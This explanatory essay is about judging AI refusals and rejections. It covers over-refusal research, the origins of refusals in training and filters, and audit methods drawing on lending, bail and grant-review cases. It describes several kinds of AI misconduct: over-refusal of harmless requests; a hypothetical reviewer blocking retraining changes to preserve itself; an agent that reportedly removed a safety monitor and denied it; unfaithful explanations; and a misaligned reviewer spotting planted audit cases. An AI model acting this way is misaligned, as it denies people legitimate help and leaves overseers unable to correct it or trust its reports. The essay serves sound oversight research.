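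OpenAI's new Model Spec treats some flat refusals as mistakes. In an example described by 日本時事新聞, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Placing the order without comment would ignore the earlier request, but refusing outright would give it too much weight, so GPT should ask whether the user wants to make an exception or wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's general reason, which is that a model that privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse." Mowshowitz welcomes the section on oversight but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

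OpenAI and Anthropic give their models different amounts of room to refuse on moral grounds. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality for a vast number of people. It prefers a chain of command in which models follow the Spec and then any applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic gives Claude more room to decline based on Claude's own ethical judgment, so its refusals depend more on values that may be flawed.

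Under either set of rules, the AI reviewer could block a training change if the company had given it that job, but it could not resist an override or invent a risk to win the argument. The company could also limit the reviewer further, letting it refuse to help with a change but not prevent people from making it. This would remove most of the reviewer's power to steer training, but it would also remove a safeguard when the reviewer was right and engineers with a deadline didn't want to listen.

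An overseer cannot tell from any of this how a particular model will behave. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the new version appeared, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### The off-switch game

A machine faces the overseer's problem in reverse when a person tells it to stop without giving a reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses this situation. In its model, a robot's goal is to do what its human wants, but it is uncertain how much the human would value its plan. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

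Suppose the plan is worth 4 to the human if it is good and −5 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 0.4 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 2.4 if the human always recognises a bad plan, because the robot keeps the gains and avoids the losses. Waiting is worth less if the human makes mistakes.

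| Robot's belief that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 95% | 3.55 | 3.8 | 6% |

The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to accept being switched off, and that reason weakens as it grows more confident. A robot that is 95% confident should wait for a human's decision only if the human errs less than about 6% of the time. A robot that was certain would gain nothing by waiting, even if it was wrong. This explains why both companies ask their models to accept correction even when they are confident. A model that deferred only when it was unsure would resist correction in the cases where a confident mistake did the most harm.

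*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that a robot with information the human lacks may also do better by not waiting for the human's decision, even if the human is perfectly rational. To the robot, the human's decision to switch it off is then an unexplained rejection by a less informed judge.

The head of training can't justify deferring to the AI reviewer simply by swapping the human's and the robot's roles in the game. In the game, the robot shares the human's aims by assumption, and the human's preferences define what counts as a good plan. Nobody can assume that the reviewer shares the company's aims, and the reviewer's preferences don't define what is good for the company.

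## Where a language model's refusals come from

The AI reviewer is a language model, so it may block a change because of habits its developers trained into it for other purposes. Suppose the change adds a file of dangerous requests so that the next model can learn to refuse them. The reviewer might reject the file because it was trained to avoid such material, or a separate filter might stop the file before the reviewer reads it. If the company's software records every unapproved change as blocked, the head of training can't tell either case from one in which the reviewer found a real fault.

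### How training produces refusals

A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't give it a consistent habit of refusing anything. Developers then train it on example requests paired with the responses they want, some of which are refusals. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) explains the next stage, preference training, in which people or other models rank alternative responses to the same request and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If the rankers favor refusals whenever a request looks risky, the model learns to refuse such requests.

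Developers can also use written principles to train a model. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own responses according to a list of principles, and an AI system ranks responses in place of people. In 2024, OpenAI described a method that trains models to reason about the text of the company's safety rules before they respond. In both methods, the principles affect the model through training, and what it learns may differ from what the people who wrote them meant.

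Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that training a model to refuse harmful requests can also teach it to refuse harmless ones that resemble them. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of requests from a training set, so that a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one for help opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. An "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3, which refuses very little, turned down 4% of these harmless requests. After training on the original harmful requests paired with refusals, it turned down all the harmless ones. Mixing ordinary harmless requests into the training lowered the figure only to 71%.

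What a model learns to refuse depends heavily on the harmless examples it sees in training alongside the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues trained a model on data that included about 22,000 ordinary harmless requests, and it refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. It had learned to refuse harmless wording that happened to appear in harmful requests, and the refusals spread to unrelated tasks. When they instead included 248 harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, the model refused 1% of the problems and still refused at least 92% of harmful requests.

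These were small models, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is unreliable. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that a similar method put the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 33%, while AI judges that read the full responses put it at 21%. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers. But miscounting can hardly explain a rise from 4% to 100%. Commercial models also show a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests in coding-related security tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused harmless ones more often.

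### Filters that act before the model does

Providers often add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and responses for dangerous content. A classifier can stop a request before the main model answers it, or withhold an answer that the model has already written.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier of this kind. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, so that people could use Fable 5 for other things while work on the classifier continued. Anthropic later rewrote the rules from which it trains the classifier, and the retrained version, released in August, diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in Anthropic's tests. The classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. A patient whose question about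 lab results went to the weaker model in July and to Fable 5 in August might have mistaken the change in the classifier for Fable 5 becoming less cautious.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different filters, and Fable's include strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If one of these filters blocks a request that Mythos would answer, the rejection is not evidence about the model's aims.

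In some systems, filters account for a large share of all rejections. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public tests to six models in August 2026. Classifiers stopped 794 of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model refused another 790, so about half of the apparent refusals came from the classifiers. Classifiers also stopped 146 prompts sent to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, but none sent to two of the other models.

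Jordan could separate filter blocks from refusals because providers return status codes to programmers. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) had to rely more on inference in *RefusalBench*. They gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design and found that 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. Rewording the general instructions that preceded each prompt changed the refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 7 percentage points, and those of three other companies' models by 27 to 87 points. Weidener and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's refusals probably came from the systems around its models rather than from the models themselves.

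People using a chat window usually have less information about where a refusal came from. When Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise published material about military uses of AI, El Touny at first learned only that it was "blocked content". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised it.

Some interventions are invisible to the user. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, which disclosed safeguards that made the model less useful for developing frontier language models. The safeguards could alter the user's prompt or the model's internal workings, and Anthropic did not tell users when they were active. An engineer who got poor advice on a training pipeline because of these safeguards might have suspected incompetence or sabotage by a misaligned model. By June 11, Anthropic had switched to a classifier like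 those it used for other subjects.

Filters can also distort a model's measured performance. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% because of its safeguards. A company that wants to know its AI reviewer's error rates therefore has to record whether each rejection came from the reviewer itself or from a filter. Otherwise it may distrust a good reviewer because of an overcautious filter.

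### Whether the model registers harm

Researchers can also look for the origin of a refusal inside the model. As a language model processes a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers. A "direction" is a pattern of change in those numbers that goes with a concept or behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a direction for refusal. Adding it to a model's internal state made the model refuse harmless tasks, such as listing three health benefits of yoga.

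This left open whether the direction represented a judgment that the request was harmful or just a tendency to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a separate direction for harm. Pushing a model's state along either direction could make it refuse a harmless request. To distinguish them, the researchers asked the model whether the request could cause harm. It tended to answer yes when pushed along the harm direction, but generally still answered no when pushed along the refusal direction. The "no" is weaker evidence than the "yes", because a push toward refusing might itself make the model more likely to say "no".

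The researchers' summary, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reports a similar split in models whose internal states had not been altered. When a model refused a harmless request, its internal state at the end of the request resembled its state for other harmless requests. Just before the response began, its state resembled the one for harmful requests that it refuses. The model seemed to represent the request as harmless but refuse it anyway.

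*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used four kinds of request to test whether a language model refuses because a request is actually harmful or because it contains alarming words. The paper used a probe, a simple detector that reads one concept from the model's internal state, to score how strongly the model represented each request as harmful.

| Request | Refusal rate | Average harm score (0 to 1) |
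|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmful, without alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, without alarming words | 8% | 0.04 |

The model refused every harmful request regardless of wording, so it was responding mainly to harm. But alarming words also made it refuse many harmless requests, even though their harm scores stayed low. A refusal with a low harm score therefore suggests that the model reacted to something superficial, the same kind of fault as reacting to a file name or an applicant's first name. Alarming words did raise the average harm score somewhat, so the model may have mistaken some of the harmless requests for harmful ones.

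A low harm score can also mean that the model refused because it lacked knowledge, tools or context. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct internal directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with a common core. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals based on the model's limitations. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that refusals for safety and for lack of knowledge share a dominant direction, so detecting that direction doesn't distinguish between them. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default to answer questions about people, and that recognising a name switched this default off. If the AI reviewer works similarly, it might block a change only because it is unfamiliar.

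A high harm score would show that the reviewer represents the change as harmful, which would give some support to the deference reading. The score would not show that the reviewer is right or that it shares the company's idea of harm. A misaligned reviewer that valued its own traits might represent any threat to them as harmful. The findings on harm and refusal come largely from small models that outsiders can inspect. The company can inspect its own reviewer, but it would first have to check that a harm score developed for dangerous requests is meaningful for changes whose main danger is a failed training run.

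### How often refusals are misplaced

Researchers usually measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with prompts that look dangerous but aren't. Jordan's August 2026 results are among the newest for widely used models. The table shows how often each model refused prompts from three such tests, excluding blocks by filters. A response counted as a refusal only if two AI judges agreed that it was one.

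| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 16% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 33% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 10% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 26% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7% | 15% |

Current models make few errors on XSTest, an older test, but they still refuse many prompts in newer tests. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models, which fits these figures. But if blocks by its filter are counted as refusals, its rate on OR-Bench-Hard rises from 6% to 24%, the third highest of the six models. In September, Anthropic said that the classifiers for Fable 5.1 would continue to block some harmless uses out of caution.

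Refusals also depend partly on chance. When Jordan resent the harmless prompts that models had refused four more times, the models usually refused again, but 2% to 15% of the prompts, depending on the model, got both refusals and answers. A looser way of counting disputed responses raised that range to 22% to 34%. A single refusal may therefore not mean that the model would consistently refuse the prompt.

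A low refusal rate doesn't prove good judgment either. Weidener and colleagues gave models the same protein-design task but varied how dangerous the target protein was. They scored each model with Youden's J, here the refusal rate for the most dangerous targets minus the rate for harmless ones. By this measure, the sound reviewer in the earlier example would score 0.85, and the faulty one, which rejects changes at random, would score 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although six models refused more prompts overall. The model that refused the most turned down 94.6% of all prompts. A third of the prompts were harmless, so it must have refused at least 84% of those.

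All these tests concern whether the request is dangerous. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested instead whether models refuse to help people break rules that don't deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. They had a language model write 1,290 cases, including some with fair rules for comparison. They used automated checks to keep only cases in which a reasonable person would see the injustice at once. They then collected responses from 18 model versions from seven families.

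The models failed to help with 75% of requests to evade indefensible rules, either refusing outright or offering only sympathy and general information. Some of these requests called for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to commit fraud, but even with those excluded, the models failed to help 60% of the time. They were only somewhat more willing to help people evade bad rules (25%) than fair ones (4%). Grok 4 helped with 58% of the bad-rule cases but also with 34% of the fair-rule cases, so it was more permissive but not clearly better at telling the two apart.

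Over half of the refusals in bad-rule cases included some discussion of whether the rule was justified, though the true share is probably lower because human reviewers found that the AI judge was too quick to identify such reasoning. Models often raised the relevant moral question and then refused anyway. These refusals may not all be mistakes, since a model has only the user's account of a dispute and can't verify it. But an AI reviewer with the same tendency might block a change for departing from the company's written procedure, even if the engineers had explained why the procedure didn't fit.

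Even an innocent explanation can make refusals more likely. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* describes a small 2025 test, run three times, in which four models had to rewrite 100 harmful requests as harmless ones of the same length and technical level. Adding "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave incomplete or poor answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task.

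These models are now old, and the test doesn't show why the phrase had this effect. The models may have reacted to the wording itself, or they may have learned that people with bad intentions often claim to be doing research. Telling these explanations apart requires controlled experiments like those the UK AI Security Institute has run on refusals. The result matters to the company because its engineers would naturally describe a file of dangerous requests as safety research.

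### Whether the model can explain its refusals

Asking the model where a refusal came from is simple but unreliable. If a filter stopped the request, the model played no part in the decision, and any reason it gives is a guess. Even when the model itself refused, its explanation may leave out the real cause.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have known that the hint had changed the answer.

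Another team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had probably learned that explanation from human writing, separately from learning to add.

Models have some access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a concept to a model's internal state and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported one about 20% of the time under the best conditions. When Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's response and asked about it, the model usually called the word a mistake. When Lindsey also planted the matching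 concept in the model's earlier internal state, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for choosing it that an overseer would have had no cause to doubt.

Models may also predict their refusals poorly. Jordan asked Opus 5 to write 40 questions that it would refuse, and only 9 were usable, meaning that Opus 5 refused them at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 sol wrote 28 usable questions out of 40 when it could see real examples of refused and answered questions, but only 10 out of 100 when it worked from a written description. Opus 5 therefore seems to have known something about its own refusals, but examples of past decisions were a better guide. The company could likewise learn more from its reviewer's past blocks than from asking the reviewer what it tends to block.

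A model's failure to explain a refusal is not good evidence of bad intent. People can't explain how they recognise a friend's face, and a model may be just as unable to explain why it refused. A false explanation doesn't prove deceit either. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it does addition, though it had no apparent reason to lie.

The experiment with hints gives a rough idea of how weak such evidence is. Suppose a sound reviewer leaves out the real cause of a decision 75% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, while a misaligned one always leaves it out. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 0.75, or about 1.3. If the company discovered that the reviewer's stated reason was not the real one, the chance of misalignment would rise only from 10% to about 13%. But even an honest reviewer can't assure anyone that its blocks rest on real faults if it doesn't know what triggers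 them.

### What the origin of a block means for the two readings

A block is stronger evidence of a fault when nothing in the change looks alarming on the surface. Suppose the company's reviewer behaved like the model in the test of harm and wording, which refused all harmful requests, 59% of harmless ones with alarming words and 8% of harmless ones without them. If a change has a 5% chance of being harmful before review, a block raises that to about 40% when the change has no alarming words, but only to about 8% when it does. With the earlier costs, the company should defer when the chance of harm is above 9%, so it would drop the plainly worded change and go ahead with the one that has alarming words.

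This assumes that alarmingly worded changes are no more likely than others to be harmful. If 10% of them were harmful, a blocked one would have about a 16% chance of being harmful, and the company should defer after all. The company therefore needs to know how often alarming wording accompanies harm, as well as how often it causes false rejections.

When a filter blocks a change, the company learns mainly that the change resembles something the filter's designers wanted to stop. That may be a good reason to look at the change again, but the company learns little about the reviewer from it. The person to ask is whoever wrote the filter's rules, who may know whether they meant to cover a case like this or accepted blocking it as part of a safety margin.

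A surface trigger in the reviewer itself supports only the milder form of the warning reading. Ordinary refusal training produces such triggers in models with no misaligned aims, so the company should repair the reviewer and check its other blocks for the same trigger. The company has more reason to suspect misalignment if no filter was involved, the change contains nothing alarming, the harm score is low and the reviewer knows the subject well. Even then, a single block might be a chance error. Several such blocks would be much harder to explain as chance errors if all the blocked changes would have made the next model less like the reviewer.

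## Checking rejections against outcomes

Because a blocked change never runs, nothing shows when a block was wrong, and the reviewer's record looks better than it is. Researchers call this gap *selective labels*, because only the cases that somebody selected for acceptance have a known outcome, or label.

### Outcomes for accepted cases only

Suppose a lender's AI system judges 1,000 applicants and accepts 600, of whom 540 repay. Its accuracy across all applicants is:

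P(accepted) × P(repays | accepted) + P(rejected) × P(would not repay | rejected)

The lender's records contain everything needed to calculate the system's accuracy except how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. The system was right 94% of the time if none of them would have repaid, and 54% of the time if all of them would have. More data on accepted applicants can't narrow that range.

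The lender is more likely to quote the repayment rate among accepted applicants, which is 90%. That figure can rise when the system becomes needlessly strict. If the system had also rejected another 100 of the accepted applicants, 80 of whom would have repaid, the rate among the remaining 500 would be 92%, despite the 80 new false rejections.

The term "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), in which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues considered American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Only released defendants can miss a court date, so nobody knows how many of the detained would have done so. Estimates based on released defendants with similar records may be too low, because judges also see things that aren't in the records, such as how a defendant behaves in court, and the detained may therefore be riskier than their records suggest.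 An opaque system causes the same difficulty if it responds to something in a proposal that nobody else has recorded.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018), a study of New York City, uses differences between judges to test an algorithm's choices against known outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, and cases reach them more or less at random. An algorithm then picks ten more people to detain from the lenient judge's 90, which leaves 80 whose outcomes are all known. If fewer of these 80 miss court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut missed court appearances by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42% without more missed appearances.

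A company with a single AI reviewer could imitate this by running it at two levels of strictness and assigning each change to one of them at random. The company would learn whether the extra blocks at the stricter level were worth having, but nothing about changes that the reviewer blocks at both levels.

Lenders have long known of this problem. They call the attempt to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved "reject inference". Hand and Henley concluded in a 1993 paper that it can't work reliably without extra information or assumptions about the people rejected. Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003), in *Sample Selection Bias in Credit Scoring Models*, used data from a lender that had turned almost nobody away. When they built a scoring model using only the safest-looking applicants and tested it on similar people, it seemed more accurate than it was for applicants in general, sometimes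 by a wide margin. But at the cutoffs the lender had previously used, leaving out applicants who would have been rejected made little difference.

Tracking what happens to rejected people doesn't fully solve the problem, because a rejection can cause the poor outcome that later seems to justify it. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a 2018 study of Dutch researchers whose applications had scored just above or just below a funding threshold. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, partly because the rejected researchers were less likely to apply again. A funder that compared the two groups' careers might take the gap as evidence that it had chosen well, even though its decision had helped to create the gap.

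### The CRANE funding call

CRANE is a British cybersecurity research network funded by a research council within UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body. In June 2026, it invited proposals for pilot projects. The call, published online as *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, offered about £580,000 in total and up to £50,000 per project. One suggested research topic was how to "avoid automation bias and maintain meaningful human control" when people work with AI.

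*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, September 25, 2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before any person read them. After a backlash from academics, CRANE promised to review all the proposals again, according to *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, October 5, 2026).

The call document from CRANE (2026) had told applicants that the network "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. What happened fits this description only if it is read narrowly, to mean that the panel ranks whatever proposals the AI leaves. An applicant could reasonably have expected a person to read each proposal. The document didn't name the tool, explain how the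 tool would assess proposals or say that it could reject one by itself. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the tool applied the published criteria, such as novelty and value for money.

The document also promised that any use of AI would keep proposals confidential. This was disputed too. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* lists press coverage that includes an article headlined "Funder defends data security after 'AI-based triage' row".

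CRANE's page for the call gives no results from the reassessment. The results could show how often the tool was wrong, provided the new reviewers don't know which proposals it rejected and CRANE publishes how many of those the panel would fund. Because the check came late, the repeat review also delays applicants whose proposals the AI had passed. CRANE had planned to announce decisions by September 11 and start projects between October and December.

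### How well language models score grant applications

UKRI announced on September 10 that it would explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial comparing AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) already reports a similar study, which gave six models 2,267 applications from four UK funding calls held in 2023. The best model, Google's medium-sized Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times under varied instructions, and the researchers averaged the scores.

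They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the applications in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Scores compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemma and the average of the reviewers | 0.26 |
| Gemma and one reviewer | 0.19 |
| One reviewer and another | 0.24 |
| Gemma and the average of the panel | 0.17 |
| Gemma and one panel member | 0.14 |
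| One panel member and another | 0.38 |

Gemma predicted a reviewer's scores almost as well as another reviewer did, largely because reviewers agreed so little. If the reviewers' average is correct, Gemma would pick the better of two proposals 57% to 61% of the time. Panel members agreed more, but they had already seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which probably made their own scores more similar. Only shortlisted proposals had panel scores, so selective labels affect this study as well.

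These figures may understate what AI can do. Gemma read only two sections of each application, and UKRI's confidentiality rules limited the researchers to models that could run offline in a secure environment. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that scores like these might help a funder find the weakest proposals and reject them quickly, but are too weak to replace experts on the final panel.

The harm from quick rejections depends on the share of proposals rejected. If Gemma's and the reviewers' scores follow a joint normal distribution with the 0.26 correlation in the table, a funder that used Gemma's scores to reject half of the proposals, as CRANE's tool did, would lose about 31% of those that reviewers would have placed in the top tenth. Rejecting only the lowest sixth would lose about 7%. CRANE's tool may have been better or worse than Gemma, but rejecting half of the proposals leaves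 much less room for error than rejecting a sixth.

Spain's la Caixa Foundation used a model to screen applications to a biomedical call. According to Science|Business, the model screened out about one in six, and two people reviewed those rejections. *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in one round the model flagged 122 of 714 applications and the reviewers reinstated 46. Of the 638 that went on to specialist review, 34 won funding, or about 5%. At that rate, about 95% of rejections made at random would also look correct, because those applications would have failed anyway. The most informative figure would be the number of reinstated applications that won funding, which would be two or three if they did as well as the others.

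### Letting a random few through

An audit sample is a random set of rejected cases that people either let through or review independently to count the errors. Letting cases through is the only way to see what would have happened. The lender could give loans to 40 randomly chosen applicants from the 400 it rejected. If ten repaid, it would estimate that about 100 of all 400 would have.

The cases to audit should be drawn at random after the system has decided, so that it can't treat them differently, and nobody should be able to swap one case for another. If engineers choose which rejected changes to try, they will choose the ones they trust most, and the system will look worse than it is. The company's past overrides are misleading for the same reason. People who know a case is part of an audit may also watch it more closely and prevent harm that would otherwise have occurred.

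With the costs used earlier, letting through a blocked change that nobody has reviewed would cost the company about $770,000 on average, because 44% of such changes are harmful. Knowing whether its reviewer was faulty would gain the company $900,000 over 1,000 changes, so two such trials would cost more than the knowledge was worth. Blocks on carefully reviewed changes are much cheaper to audit, because the company does better on average by overriding them and only has to record what happens.

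Some funders already choose partly by lot among proposals that pass an initial review. This can show whether ranking those proposals more finely would have been worthwhile, but not whether the initial rejections were right.

### Blind review of an audit sample

People can also judge rejected cases without letting them through. Reviewers should see a mixture of accepted and rejected cases without the system's verdicts, since people tend to go along with a verdict they have seen. La Caixa's reviewers knew which applications the model had flagged. This could have made them too reluctant to reinstate applications, or too ready to do so because they were sceptical of the model.

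Blind review measures agreement with human reviewers, which is a poor substitute for the truth when those reviewers disagree with one another. Suppose Gemma rejected the lower half of a call and one reviewer then scored every proposal. On the same bell-curve assumption, the reviewer would place about 44% of the rejected proposals in the upper half. The figure would still be about 42% if another human reviewer had made the rejections. An audit should therefore compare Gemma's rate with a human reviewer's, and average several reviewers' scores to reduce the noise.

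Blind review is better at exposing shallow errors than at testing whether a system can find faults that people can't. If a system did find such faults, many of its correct rejections would appear false to reviewers.

The main drawback of an audit is the expert time it takes, which funders hope to save by using AI. But an audit needs only a sample. If CRANE had asked people to read a random tenth of the rejected proposals before it announced any decisions, it might have found a serious problem without reviewing every proposal twice.

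### Planting cases of known quality

An overseer can slip in cases whose correct answer is already known. The company could take changes that ran without trouble, give them new names and descriptions, resubmit them, and count how many the reviewer blocks. It could also submit changes with serious faults to measure how many the reviewer catches.

Planted cases are especially useful for testing a specific suspicion. The selective reviewer imagined earlier rejects 80% of harmless changes that would make the next model less like itself, while a sound reviewer rejects 5% of them. If those were the only two kinds of reviewer, each planted change of this kind that the reviewer blocked would raise the odds that it is misaligned sixteenfold. Three blocks in three separate attempts would raise the probability of misalignment from 10% to more than 99%.

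Skilled people need time to prepare realistic planted cases, and each case can be used only a few times before it becomes recognisable. A misaligned reviewer that recognises a planted case can answer it correctly. A funder that resubmits old proposals has a related problem, because a language model may have learned from published papers which projects succeeded.

The choice of cases can also introduce selective labels, because a change can only have run without trouble if somebody approved it. If the reviewer has always blocked a certain kind of harmless change, the company's archive will contain no recent examples of it to plant. Changes from before the company had an AI reviewer are a better source, although people approved those too.

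### Counting reversals on appeal

Appeals are an easy way to collect evidence, because the people rejected supply much of it. They may also have information that the system lacked, such as a medical record. But the people who appeal are not a random sample of those rejected.

Suppose that nH Predict led to 10,000 denials and that, roughly in line with the figures in the lawsuit, 20 patients appealed and 18 of them won. From these appeals alone, we could conclude only that the share of wrong denials was between 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was right, and 99.98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong.

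The reversal rate can also change when the system doesn't. If an insurer makes appeals harder, only patients with very strong cases may persist, so a larger share of them win. Making appeals easier can have the opposite effect. A reversal also doesn't prove the original decision was a mistake, because the patient may have supplied new evidence or the insurer may have given in to avoid legal costs.

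La Caixa avoided this selection bias by reviewing every flagged application, whether or not the applicant complained. Its reviewers reversed 38% of all the model's rejections. An institution that waits for appeals can still use them to choose what to audit. If several appeals about the same kind of case succeed, that is a reason to audit a random sample of such cases.

### How many cases to audit

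If a share p of all rejections is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen rejections are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. An overseer who finds no errors can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. For small p, that limit is:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An audit of 300 rejections with no errors therefore shows that at most about 1% of the system's rejections are wrong. The limit rises if the audit finds any errors.

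| Rejections audited | Upper limit with no errors | With one error | With three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

This limit applies to the share of rejections that are wrong, which can be much higher than the share of good proposals that the system rejects. The sound reviewer in the earlier example blocks only 5% of harmless changes, but about half of the unreviewed changes it blocks are harmless.

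The company can also use the rule in reverse, to test whether blocks prevent any harm. When a sound reviewer blocks changes that have already passed careful review, about 8% of the blocked changes are harmful. If the company overrides 36 such blocks and no harm follows, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 8% of the changes its reviewer blocks are harmful. A longer run without harm would suggest that the reviewer isn't finding what a sound one would. A sound reviewer blocks about 5.4% of changes that have passed careful review, so the company would need to propose more than 650 of them to collect 36 blocks.

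The rule holds only if the auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only half of the false rejections, 300 clean cases support a limit of 2%, not 1%. The audited cases must also be independent and come from the same version of the system. Suppose CRANE's reassessment covered 50 rejected proposals and found none that deserved funding. That would show that the tool wrongly rejected no deserving proposals in this call. For the next call, it would support a limit no lower than about 6%, and only if the new proposals were similar.

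A random audit is least likely to catch a system that seldom misbehaves. If one rejection in 1,000 serves a misaligned aim, a random sample of 300 rejections has a 74% chance of including none of them. The company should therefore audit more heavily where a misaligned reviewer would have the most to gain, and examine every rejection that concerns the reviewer's own retraining or replacement.

### Harms too severe to test by trial

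Suppose one blocked change in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe. If the company let 300 blocked changes through, it would have a 26% chance of causing one. If it saw no harm, it could conclude only that the rate was probably below 1%, ten times the true rate. Letting more changes through would improve the estimate but make a catastrophe more likely.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli described this limit for aircraft software in a 1993 paper. They considered systems that should fail less than once in a billion hours of flight. Testing a single copy for that long would take more than 100,000 years. They concluded that nobody could establish such reliability by running the software and counting failures.

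Some rejections can be checked without allowing the harm. An expert can judge whether a biology question that a filter blocked was dangerous, and no one has to answer it. The company can plant a severe fault in a change it never intends to run and see whether the reviewer finds it. This second test measures how well the reviewer detects known kinds of danger, but not how often real proposals contain them or whether it would detect a new kind.

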